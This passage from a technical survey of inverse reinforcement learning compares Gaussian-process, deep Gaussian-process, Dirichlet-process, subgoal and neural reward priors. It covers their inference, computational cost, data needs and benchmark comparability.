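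*Guided Cost Learning*, *Watch This* and the Google Maps study did not include a GP in their comparisons, so their results are not evidence that a network learns a better reward than a GP from the same features and demonstrations. That question has been tested far less than the popularity of networks might suggest.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the 2015 gradient, mostly with richer inputs. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) uses one block of convolutional layers to extract features and another to turn them into a reward map. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts a reward map from images and the paths of people nearby. *TravSUITE* (2026) learns cost maps for off-road driving from the difference between the expert's state visits and those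 of a planned path, so it needs one good path instead of the expected visits over all paths.

Deep methods' need for data remains a concern. According to *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier deep methods required several long demonstrations and many training iterations. Its own algorithm updates the network with each new demonstration. The paper represents the cost only with neural networks but notes that other forms would also work.

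Adversarial training has a reputation for instability, which *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) mentions in its work on arranging the components of a computer chip. One of its methods learns the action values Q first and then rearranges the Bellman equation to get the reward:

r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

Other researchers have changed the form of the reward. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the MaxEnt framework but bases the reward on distances. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method for video in which a network encodes each frame as a vector, and the reward depends on the distance between the vectors for the current frame and the goal frame. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) explains that some visual reward models score task progress directly from observations instead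 of trying to explain behaviour, so they can give a high score to a robot that completes the task in a way no demonstrator did.

Neural networks have not replaced every other approach. Katupilla and Lakshminath returned to a Dirichlet process in 2026, and *GRACE* criticises the usual learned rewards as black boxes and writes rewards as code instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits MaxEnt IRL into two standard problems. A classifier estimates the policy, and regression then estimates the action values, from which the reward follows once the analyst fixes a normalisation to remove the ambiguity. The method's guarantees don't depend on a network, so GP regression could in principle estimate the action values.

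*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a distribution over rewards, which provides the uncertainty estimates that DeepIRL lacks. The distribution depends on the chosen prior and approximating family, and the paper does not claim to recover a unique true reward. It leaves correlations between the rewards of different state-action pairs to future work, although a GP kernel would model them from the start.

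## Stacked Gaussian processes as a reward model (DGP-IRL)

GPIRL generalised badly on Binaryworld because its kernel compares patterns cell by cell, but the reward depends on how many cells are blue. A neural network can learn a better comparison from the demonstrations, and so can a Gaussian process (GP) that takes its inputs from another GP. In deep Gaussian process IRL (DGP-IRL), Jin and colleagues use one GP layer to turn the given features into new ones and a second GP to turn those into a reward. They first posted the method in December 2015 and last revised it in May 2017.

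### Two layers

The model describes the demonstrations in four steps:

1. For each state, the first layer maps the given features x to J latent values b. Each latent value is a separate GP function of x.
2. Adding a little noise, with variance 1/λ, gives the latent features h.
3. The second layer, a single GP, maps h to the reward r.
4. The demonstrator acts on this reward according to the MaxEnt model.

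With capital letters for the values at all n states, the joint probability is

P(D,r,H,B|X) = P(D|r) · p(r|H) · p(H|B) · p(B|X).

DGP-IRL infers the latent features together with the reward, so it can place two states close together in latent space even if their original features have little in common.

Suppose on Binaryworld the first layer has learned a single latent feature, the number of blue cells. The table shows how strongly the rewards of two patterns covary when the kernel compares their nine colours (variance and weights of 1) and when it compares their blue-cell counts (variance of 1, weight of 8).

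| Pair of patterns | Cells that differ | Same reward? | Covariance from colours | Covariance from count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blue cells, and four others blue instead | 8 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Four blue cells, and the same four plus one | 1 | No | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The kernel on colours gets both pairs wrong. With the kernel on the count, learning the reward of one pattern with four blue cells determines the reward of all 126 such patterns.

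The reward is a jagged function of the nine colours, but it is a composition of two simple functions. The first layer learns the count, which is linear in the colours and which a GP with small feature weights can approximate well. The second layer then only has to learn how the reward depends on that one number.

GPIRL's warped kernel can't do the same because it transforms each feature separately, and counting requires a layer that combines them. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, so warping it has the same effect as changing its weight.

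### Why standard inference fails

Researchers developed deep GPs mainly for regression, where the final output y can be measured. Even then, the latent features are unknown, so the probability of the data is an average over all their possible values. *Bayesian Optimization using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2019) explains that this average has no closed form because the latent features enter the next layer through the inverse of a covariance matrix.

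The usual remedy is variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. *Efficient Global Optimization using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a version in which the latent features have independent Gaussian distributions. An optimiser adjusts their means and variances to raise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. In regression with Gaussian noise, this bound involves the average of (y − r)², which depends only on the mean and variance of r. Both have formulas for common kernels.

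IRL data contains actions but no y. The log likelihood of an action is not a squared error, so the mean and variance of each reward aren't enough to compute its average. Even for a single choice between options worth r and 0, the log probability of the first is −log(1 + exp(−r)), and its average over a Gaussian r has no closed form. In an MDP, each action depends on the rewards of many states at once. One could estimate the average from random draws of the reward, but each draw would require solving the soft Bellman equation again.

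This obstacle arises because the rewards are unobserved, not because the features are latent. In *Planning from Images with Deep Latent Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2020), an encoder network turns images into latent states and a GP predicts the reward from them. The agent observes the rewards during training, so the method can use the ordinary GP likelihood for them.

### The variational distribution and its bound

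Jin and colleagues make the average trivial by giving the rewards and latent features no spread. Both layers have inducing points. In the first, they have positions W in the original feature space and latent values V. In the second, they have positions Z in latent space and rewards u. Let A = K_XW K_WW⁻¹, the matrix that extends the first layer's values from W to all states. The approximate posterior is

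- q(u) = a point mass at ũ
- q(H) = a point mass at H̃ = AṼ
- q(V) = a product of Gaussians, with mean ṽⱼ and covariance Gⱼ for latent feature j
- q(B|V) = p(B|V), the first GP's own prediction given V.

There is now only one possible reward function,

r̃ = K_H̃Z K_ZZ⁻¹ ũ,

so each optimisation step has to solve the soft Bellman equation just once, as in GPIRL. The objective is

L = log P(D|r̃) + log p(ũ) − KL(q(V)‖p(V)) − (λ/2) Σ tr(Σ_B + AGⱼAᵀ) + (nJ/2) log(λ/2π),

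where Σ_B is the first layer's remaining variance given V, and the sum runs over the J latent features. The terms do the following:

- log P(D|r̃) measures how well the reward explains the actions.
- log p(ũ) is the GP log density of the inducing rewards. It favours rewards that vary smoothly over latent space.
- The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of V has moved from its prior. It penalises a first layer that distorts the feature space more than the demonstrations require.
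- The trace term penalises uncertainty in the first layer's outputs, because the point mass H̃ represents them badly when they could take many values.
- The last term comes from the noise between the layers and depends only on λ.

L is a lower bound on the joint log density of the demonstrations, ũ, and H̃. It is not strictly a lower bound on the log probability of the demonstrations, because it omits the KL divergence of a point mass from a continuous prior, which is infinite. A density, unlike the probability of a set of actions, can exceed 1, and log p(ũ) can rise without limit as the kernel's variance shrinks, so maximizing L alone is not a reliable way to set that variance. GPIRL needed extra penalties because of the same flaw.

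### How Bayesian the result is

The abstract of the first version says that the variational treatment protects the model from overfitting and so provides an automatic Occam's razor. This is partly right. Averaging over V does penalise unnecessary flexibility in the first layer. Take a single state that is also an inducing point, with λ = 100 and prior variance k. After optimising the covariance G, the part of L that depends on k is

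−ṽ²/(2k) − ½ log(1 + 100k).

If fitting the demonstrations requires a latent value of 1, the penalty is 2.8 at k = 1 and 50.3 at k = 0.01, so the bound favours the more flexible layer. If it requires a value of only 0.05, the penalties are 2.3 and 0.5, and the bound favours the stiffer layer.

But V is the only quantity with any spread left apart from B, which follows from it, and this spread says nothing about how well the demonstrations determine the reward. The likelihood term uses only the mean Ṽ. Setting the derivative of L with respect to Gⱼ to zero gives

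Gⱼ = (K_WW⁻¹ + λAᵀA)⁻¹,

which contains no actions. With the kernel, λ and the inducing points held fixed, a thousand more demonstrations would leave every Gⱼ exactly as it was. So the method can use the variational distribution to limit complexity, but an agent can't use it to tell a well-supported reward from a guess.

Transfer predictions discard even this spread. For new states X⋆, DGP-IRL computes the latent features from the mean, H⋆ = K_X⋆W K_WW⁻¹ Ṽ, and then the reward from those features, r⋆ = K_H⋆Z K_ZZ⁻¹ ũ. GPIRL also returns a point estimate, but stacking makes the estimate for unfamiliar states harder to predict. Far from every inducing point, GPIRL's reward returns to zero, whereas in DGP-IRL the latent features return to zero and the state gets whatever reward the second layer has learned at the origin of latent space, which could be the highest on the map. If one of the second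 layer's inducing points lay near the origin, that layer's variance would be low and would not show that the state was unfamiliar.

### Results on three benchmarks

Jin and colleagues plot their results but do not give EVD values in the text. They report that DGP-IRL outperformed earlier methods on objectworld, and they emphasise its ability to learn from few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, there was probably little left to gain, since GPIRL's EVD in the original objectworld tests was already close to zero with 16.

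Binaryworld is the more important test because stacking Gaussian processes should help there. Both GPIRL and DGP-IRL did well on the training grids, but DGP-IRL was clearly better on new ones.

The example in *dgp irl*, a public GitHub implementation built on Levine's IRL toolkit, suggests why training and transfer differ so much. It uses a 12 × 12 grid and eight demonstrations of 144 steps each, which gives an average of eight actions per state. A method could do well on such a grid by learning the reward of each pattern separately. But there are 512 patterns, so around three-quarters of the states on a new grid would have patterns that never occurred in training. GPIRL has to infer their rewards from misleading neighbours, while DGP-IRL can use its latent features.

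The Binaryworld comparison includes GPIRL, linear methods and boosted methods (which build up a reward from many simple functions), but no neural network. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a network also beat GPIRL on this benchmark. The two papers' tests are too different to compare the network and the stacked GP by their leads over GPIRL. GPIRL did well on the training grids in the DGP-IRL paper, but clearly worse than the network in the other. The results show that learning a representation helps on Binaryworld, but not which of the two models learns it better or from fewer demonstrations. A fair test would run both on the same grids and demonstrations.

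The highway test used 64 demonstrations and measured the EVD and the probability of speeding. Jin and colleagues report that their method outperformed the others on this benchmark. Measuring speeding is useful because a policy can have a low EVD and still break the one rule the designer cares about. But the EVD was measured only on the training roads. In GPIRL's highway test, rewards based on the wrong features had also scored well on the training roads, so the result is weak evidence that the latent features would generalise.

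### Few successors

Jin and colleagues published the final version at the 2017 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, but few researchers have developed deep GP rewards further. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites DGP-IRL and GPIRL as the state of the art in nonlinear rewards, but builds on the single-layer GPIRL. Reinforcement learning researchers have more often used deep GPs to model the environment. *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning using deep Gaussian processes* (2020), for example, uses them to predict the next state.

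A related idea, the deep kernel, is more widely used. It replaces the first GP layer with a neural network. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that the kernel then measures distance in a learned feature space. The network can handle inputs such as images, for which a first GP layer would need a sensible kernel. However, the deep kernel does not average over the first layer as DGP-IRL does.

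Several recent papers combine GPs with learned representations to predict rewards or success, but they do not infer rewards from behaviour. *PolicyGuard* (2026) predicts an episode's final reward using a GP with deep recurrent kernels. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a GP on prompt embeddings to predict how often a language model will succeed. In both cases the predicted outcomes can be observed, which avoids the problem that made inference difficult in DGP-IRL.

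Reward models for language models often use a simpler variant of the deep kernel. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) keeps the language model fixed and estimates uncertainty only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters. It uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. If the final layer is linear with weights w ~ N(0, α⁻¹I), the prior covariance between two rewards is φ(x)·φ(x′)/α, where φ(x) is the embedding of answer x. This is a GP with a linear kernel on learned features. It takes little compute, but if the network gives two very different answers almost the same embedding, the model will assign almost the same uncertainty to both rewards. DGP-IRL's point estimate of the latent features has the same weakness.

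*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares its method with four Bayesian approaches that it describes as common for reward models. These are ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and MCMC on the last layer, none of which is a deep GP.

The closest successor for learning from demonstrations is *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL), from 2026. It puts the deep kernel on the optimal action values Q⋆ instead of the reward. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e. The covariance between two values is

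σᵢ σⱼ k(eᵢ,eⱼ),

where k is the same type of kernel as GPIRL's. Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives the reward in one step, as the action's value minus γ times the expected value of the next state. The next state's value is the maximum of several Gaussian action values, which is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it by a Gaussian.

The covariances have a large effect on the reward's uncertainty. Suppose that the value of an action and the value of the state it leads to both have a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 0.9. If the two are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35. If their correlation is 0.9, it is only √(1 − 1.62 + 0.81) ≈ 0.44. Values along a path tend to be positively correlated, so ignoring the correlation would greatly overstate the reward's uncertainty.

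Unlike DGP-IRL, QVIRL accounts for uncertainty about action values in its likelihood. When choosing between two actions, a demonstrator with a confidence of 1 picks the better one with probability 0.73 if its value is known to be higher by 1. If the gap instead has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, QVIRL's approximation gives about 0.69. The demonstrations can therefore change the spread of the posterior as well as its centre.

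The QVIRL paper overlooks DGP-IRL when it describes AVRIL as the only previous use of variational inference for Bayesian IRL, although DGP-IRL's variational distribution gives the reward no spread. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL and applied it to medical data and control simulations. AVRIL learns a mean and variance for each state's reward but only a point estimate of the action values, which, according to the QVIRL paper, makes the reward look too certain.

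QVIRL's tests include gridworlds, a simulated highway and two Atari games, and the paper claims the first Bayesian IRL from raw pixels. The posterior is trained only on states in the data, so the paper recommends adding states from outside the expert's demonstrations, such as those an apprentice visits. Without them, the uncertainty estimates are least reliable in states the expert never visited, which is where a cautious agent particularly needs them.

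## Data and computation each prior needs

Almost all the methods so far spend computation on the prior's own algebra, such as inverting a kernel matrix, and on solving the MDP for each proposed reward. Papers mostly discuss the algebra because the methods differ there, but the number of times the MDP is solved usually matters more.

### Operation counts on a 1,024-state grid

A 32 × 32 objectworld has 1,024 states. Value iteration solves it by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to every state. With five actions per state and up to five possible next cells per action, one pass takes about 1,024 × 5 × 5 ≈ 26,000 multiplications. At γ = 0.9, about 90 passes shrink the error ten-thousandfold, so one solution takes about 2.3 million multiplications. At γ = 0.99, it takes about ten times as many. These counts are only good to an order of magnitude, partly because processors run matrix algebra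 much more efficiently than value iteration.

GPIRL solves the MDP once at each optimisation step and needs a similar amount of computation for the gradient. It also inverts the kernel matrix, which takes time cubic in the number of inducing points. If every state is an inducing point, the inversion takes about 10⁹ operations, equivalent to more than 450 MDP solutions. With 100 inducing points, it takes about 10⁶, less than half of one solution. The inversion takes as much computation as one solution at about 130 points.

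Levine and colleagues make every visited state an inducing point, so it is easy to pass that number. Sixty-four demonstrations of 8 steps can visit 512 states, and the inversion then takes about 130 million operations. Computation also grows with the number of features. Computing the covariances between 1,024 states and 100 inducing points takes about 0.4 million operations with 4 continuous features, but 13 million with 128 discrete ones.

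Jin and colleagues state that DGP-IRL, the stacked version, needs computation proportional to nK², where n is the number of states and K is the number of inducing points. That is about 10⁷ operations here, and each step again requires solving the MDP once.

BNP-FIRL needs almost no algebra but far more MDP solutions. With 128 atomic and 4 composite features, one sweep of the sampler evaluates the likelihood up to 128 times for x, 512 times each for U and Z, 128 times for new composite features and 4 times for the weights. The total is at most 1,284 evaluations, or about 3 billion operations.

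But most of those updates leave the reward unchanged. Negating an atomic feature in a conjunction that doesn't use it has no effect, so the sampler can reuse the old likelihood. The four-feature objectworld reward that Choi and Kim print uses only three atomic features, so only 8 of the 512 updates to U and 12 of the updates to Z could alter it. At α = 1, a sweep also proposes about one new composite feature on average. A program that skips updates with no effect therefore needs at most about 150 solutions per sweep.

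DPM-BIRL needs much less computation per sweep. On a grid with 12 trajectories and 5 clusters, it needs at most 17 new MDP solutions, one for each trajectory and one for each cluster, plus the gradients. (The trajectory and cluster counts come from the *Mario Bros* test, which used a model-free method instead.) A trajectory needs a new solution only when the sampler proposes a new cluster for it, because the sampler has already solved the MDP for each existing cluster's reward. At α = 1, this happens with probability 1/12 for each trajectory, so a sweep usually needs about 6 solutions, one for the trajectories and five for the clusters.

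Each DeepIRL update, like each GPIRL step, requires solving the MDP once and computing state visitation frequencies once. With 100 inducing points and a small network, the two methods therefore need about the same amount of computation per step on this grid.

The subgoal models solve all their MDPs before sampling starts. BNIRL solves the MDP once for each visited state, so 16 demonstrations of 8 steps need at most 128 solutions. If every cell is a candidate subgoal, as ddBNIRL allows, 1,024 solutions are needed. These take about 2.4 billion operations, slightly fewer than one BNP-FIRL sweep at the full count.

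Total computation also depends on the length of the run. If GPIRL takes 200 steps from each of 5 starting points, it needs 1,000 solutions. If BNP-FIRL runs for 500 sweeps, it needs 75,000 solutions when it skips the empty updates and 642,000 when it doesn't. At a billion operations a second, GPIRL with 100 inducing points and continuous features takes several seconds, and BNP-FIRL takes 3 to 25 minutes. Computing time is therefore no reason to reject any of these methods for a grid of this size.

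Real routes are harder because each destination defines its own MDP. Choi and Kim's taxi experiment had 18 atomic features, and the final reward had 9 composite ones, which gives up to 369 likelihood evaluations per sweep. If the 400 trips in each training set all had different destinations, one sweep would need up to 147,600 solutions. (Each is cheap, since finding the best route to one destination is a shortest-path problem.)

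*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* left GPIRL out of a test on 1,832 taxi trajectories from Borlänge, Sweden, partly because solving one MDP per destination would take too much computation. But linear MaxEnt, which the paper did test on those data, needs the same solutions at every optimization step. Any extra computation for a GP would have to come from its algebra, its restarts or more steps. The number of destinations is therefore a weaker objection to GPs than the paper suggests.

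### The cost of using a learned reward

After training, GPIRL computes the reward of a new state by comparing it with every inducing point. With 100 points and 4 features, this takes about 500 multiplications and 100 exponentials. A network with 4 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units needs about 1,200 multiplications, however many demonstrations it learned from. The two are comparable in speed at this size, but with 1,000 inducing points the GP would be several times slower.

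*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents this fixed amount of computation as the network's main advantage. It hardly matters on a 1,024-state grid, because planning with the reward takes longer than computing it. It matters more when a robot has to evaluate thousands of new states every second.

Computing the GP's variance as well as its mean takes more computation than computing the mean alone. According to *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026), the computation for prediction with M inducing points is proportional to M², which is 10,000 operations per state at M = 100. The mean alone needs only about M kernel values.

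BNP-FIRL's conjunctions take very little computation to evaluate, since the objectworld reward involves only eight conditions. But the posterior mean averages over all the saved samples, so with 1,000 samples it takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the single most probable reward. On the taxi data the mean was barely more accurate, so the single reward is the better choice when speed matters.

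### Faster inference

Since 2011, research on GP regression has greatly reduced the computation needed for the algebra. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), for example, describes how to draw a random function from the prior and then correct it to agree with the data, using inducing points so that the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the data set. This method would be useful for sampling whole reward functions, but the correction requires measured function values, which IRL doesn't have. It would also save little time, since even removing the inversion altogether would make a GPIRL step less than 20% faster on the 1,024-state grid with 100 inducing points and continuous features.

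Reducing the number of MDP solutions is more promising, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews several attempts. One solves the MDP for many rewards in advance and uses the results to estimate a joint density of rewards and demonstrations, but it still works only on very small problems. Another, ValueWalk (2024), runs MCMC on the optimal action values and computes the reward from them. This takes one pass through the Bellman equation, compared with about 90 to compute the values from the reward, but MCMC still scales badly with the number of unknowns.

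QVIRL uses the same shortcut with a variational approximation in place of MCMC. The paper checks the approximation against 5,000 ValueWalk samples on each of 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with 5 demonstrations of 5 steps. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL, the earlier variational method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 75.4 for ValueWalk, 70.8 for QVIRL and −22.2 for AVRIL.

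The results for cautious planning are less encouraging. The paper also optimised policies for the worst 10% of cases under each method's posterior, then scored them under ValueWalk's. For QVIRL, optimising for the worst cases raised the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the standard errors, and lowered the average from 106.4 to 89.6. Accurate intervals for individual states evidently don't guarantee accurate estimates of a whole policy's risk.

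QVIRL differs from GPIRL in more than speed. In its grid tests, each state's reward was drawn separately from a Gaussian, so the tests don't show how much data or computation a smooth reward prior would save.

Recent work on Dirichlet processes has mostly changed the rewards inside the clusters. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) puts a Dirichlet process on top of MaxEnt IRL. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines one with a neural network, so neither the number of rewards nor their shapes are fixed in advance. It reports advantages over existing methods, and over fixing the number of intentions, on three benchmarks. Each distinct reward still defines its own MDP, so this flexibility does not reduce the number of MDPs that must be solved.

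A simpler alternative to the Dirichlet process is to start with a large number of clusters and merge rewards that produce similar behaviour. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) does this to infer what a radar is doing as it switches between tasks. This approach requires solving MDPs for clusters that are later merged, and someone has to choose the similarity threshold for merging.

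### The methods side by side

Apart from the model-free variants, every method in the table also needs the states, the actions and the transition probabilities.

| Method | What is unknown | What the designer supplies | Output | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL | Shape of the reward | Features, kernel | Point estimate | One MDP solution per step; inversion if there are many inducing points | States with similar features have opposite rewards |
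| DGP-IRL | Shape of the reward and a better set of features | Features, kernels, number of latent features | Point estimate | As GPIRL, with more algebra | Arbitrary rewards for unfamiliar states |
| BNP-FIRL | Which conjunctions matter | Yes-or-no features with the right thresholds | Samples | Up to hundreds or thousands of solutions per sweep | Rules that involve counting |
| DPM-BIRL | Number of rewards and who has which | Features, concentration | Samples | About one solution and gradient per cluster per sweep | Merged experts or tiny extra groups |
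| BNIRL | Number and location of subgoals | Confidence, concentration | Samples | One solution per candidate, before sampling | Penalties, and goals the demonstrator never reached |
| ddBNIRL | Subgoals and where or when each applies | As BNIRL, plus a distance | Samples | As BNIRL, with more candidates | Rewards spread over many states |
| DeepIRL | Shape of the reward | Features or a raw grid, network design | Point estimate | One solution and one visitation pass per update | Overfitting with few demonstrations |

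### When a prior saves demonstrations

A prior reduces the data needed by making most possible rewards very improbable, so the demonstrations only have to distinguish among the rest. A choice among five actions conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information. Recording whether each of 1,024 states is good or bad takes 1,024 bits, which requires at least 441 actions. Specifying two conjunctions of two conditions each takes only about 32 bits, because each condition is one of 128 atomic features or its negation, and 14 actions could in principle supply that much information.

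Real demonstrations need many more actions, since most actions are predictable and some are mistakes. But irrelevant features add little to the number needed. Doubling the number of features from 128 to 256 adds one bit per condition, or about two actions in all. The saving in data disappears if the reward needs hundreds of conjunctions.

How much data a Gaussian process prior saves depends on the smoothness of the reward and the number of relevant features. Suppose each feature ranges over 10 units and rewards become nearly unrelated at a distance of 2. Two relevant features then give 5² = 25 regions to learn about, four give 625, and six give 15,625. GPIRL's ability to ignore irrelevant features is therefore as important as its smooth kernel, and a reward that depends on many features would need a lot of data. If the reward is not smooth in the given features, as on Binaryworld, the kernel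 spreads evidence to the wrong states.

A Dirichlet process prior reduces the data needed from each demonstrator when several share a reward. Pooling four trajectories from one expert roughly halves the standard error compared with using one, provided the method assigns them to the same cluster. If two experts behave alike in the recorded situations but want different things elsewhere, the method will merge them and estimate both rewards incorrectly.

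Specifying a subgoal takes little information, since naming one of 1,024 cells takes 10 bits, about the same as specifying five actions. Subgoals save the most information when a few of them recur across many demonstrations, but they save none in tasks where the demonstrator mainly avoids things.

A method can also save data by choosing where the expert demonstrates, but it needs a measure of its uncertainty to do so. In QVIRL's tests on the 8 × 8 grids, the learner chose up to 30 starting states, and the expert demonstrated 5 steps from each. QVIRL's choices led to a policy almost as good as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, chosen queries led to clearly better results than random ones.

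### Reruns by other groups

*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reran GPIRL and linear MaxEnt on objectworld with Levine and colleagues' code and settings. With continuous features, GPIRL did about as well as linear MaxEnt when given four demonstrations and much better when given more than eight. This agrees with Levine and colleagues' original paper, where GPIRL needed 16 demonstrations to match the true reward.

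W-MaxEnt, the paper's own method, performed best with discrete features and fewer than 32 demonstrations. It has a linear reward but also learns how random the demonstrator is in each state. This is surprising because the paper kept Levine and colleagues' settings, in which the demonstrators are equally random in every state. The extra flexibility probably compensates for errors in the linear reward. A nonlinear prior is therefore not always the best choice for a small data set, even on the benchmark that made GPIRL well known.

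The random gridworld results in *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also favoured GPIRL. The paper recommends GPIRL when accuracy is most important, the state space is fairly small and there are few expert examples. The operation counts above are consistent with this recommendation.

The neural method's results are more mixed. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) found that it generalised very well on objectworld with 8 to 256 trajectories, but at 512 its loss rose significantly and varied widely between the five runs. More data should not make a reward worse, so this was more likely a training problem than a fault of the model. The paper's own tabular methods, which learn each state separately, did better than the network only above 256 trajectories. This gives some idea of how much less data a method can need when it shares evidence between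 states.

*CWAE-IRL* reports that, on a 10 × 10 objectworld, the neural method overestimated the reward in various places and tended to give negative rewards to states the demonstrations rarely visited. The evidence is a picture of one grid. Some of the overestimation may be a harmless shift or rescaling, but the negative rewards would make an agent avoid states merely because they are unfamiliar.

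*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) trained similar networks on a 16 × 16 objectworld with DeepIRL and with a method that estimates the demonstrator's choice probabilities from the data to avoid solving the MDP at every iteration. DeepIRL's computing time grew much faster with the number of iterations. Because the networks were nearly the same, solving the MDP repeatedly must account for most of the difference.

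### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Papers use the name "Objectworld" for several different tests. In Levine and colleagues' version, a cell has positive reward if it is within 2 cells of an object of one colour and within 3 of an object of another. Choi and Kim require distances of less than 2 and less than 3, while Jin and colleagues require at most 1 step and 3 steps. Around a single object of the closer colour, these rules allow at most 13, 9 and 5 positive-reward cells, respectively. A smaller target is harder to locate from the same number of demonstrations, whatever the method. The sizes of the penalties also differ.

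The number of demonstrations isn't comparable across papers either, because demonstrations differ in length. Sixteen demonstrations contain 128 actions in Levine and colleagues' tests and 320 in Choi and Kim's. The highway tests also differ. Jin and colleagues' road is half as long as Levine and colleagues', and their driver's top speed is three times that of traffic, compared with four times in Levine and colleagues' test.

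These differences have affected at least one published comparison. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes BNP-FIRL as about equal to GPIRL on objectworld, but relies on Choi and Kim's result instead of rerunning the method. Choi and Kim found the two about equal only when the demonstrator was optimal. With noisy demonstrators, which the tests of the neural method used, they found that BNP-FIRL did better.

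Most of the evidence also comes from small synthetic worlds in which the learner knows the exact transition probabilities. If those probabilities were wrong, every method here would mistake some of the demonstrator's responses to the true dynamics for preferences. For example, if a driver avoids a road because it is slower than the model assumes, the learned reward will penalize that road. None of the objectworld tests would detect this error, because the learner and the demonstrator use the same transition probabilities.

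The simulated demonstrators are also convenient for the methods being tested. GPIRL's experts, and QVIRL's on the small grids and in the Atari games, followed the rule that each method's likelihood assumes. The random actions in Choi and Kim's tests and in DeepIRL's depart only mildly from such a rule, because they don't depend on the state or on earlier mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, and a flexible prior can more easily represent these as preferences than a linear reward can.
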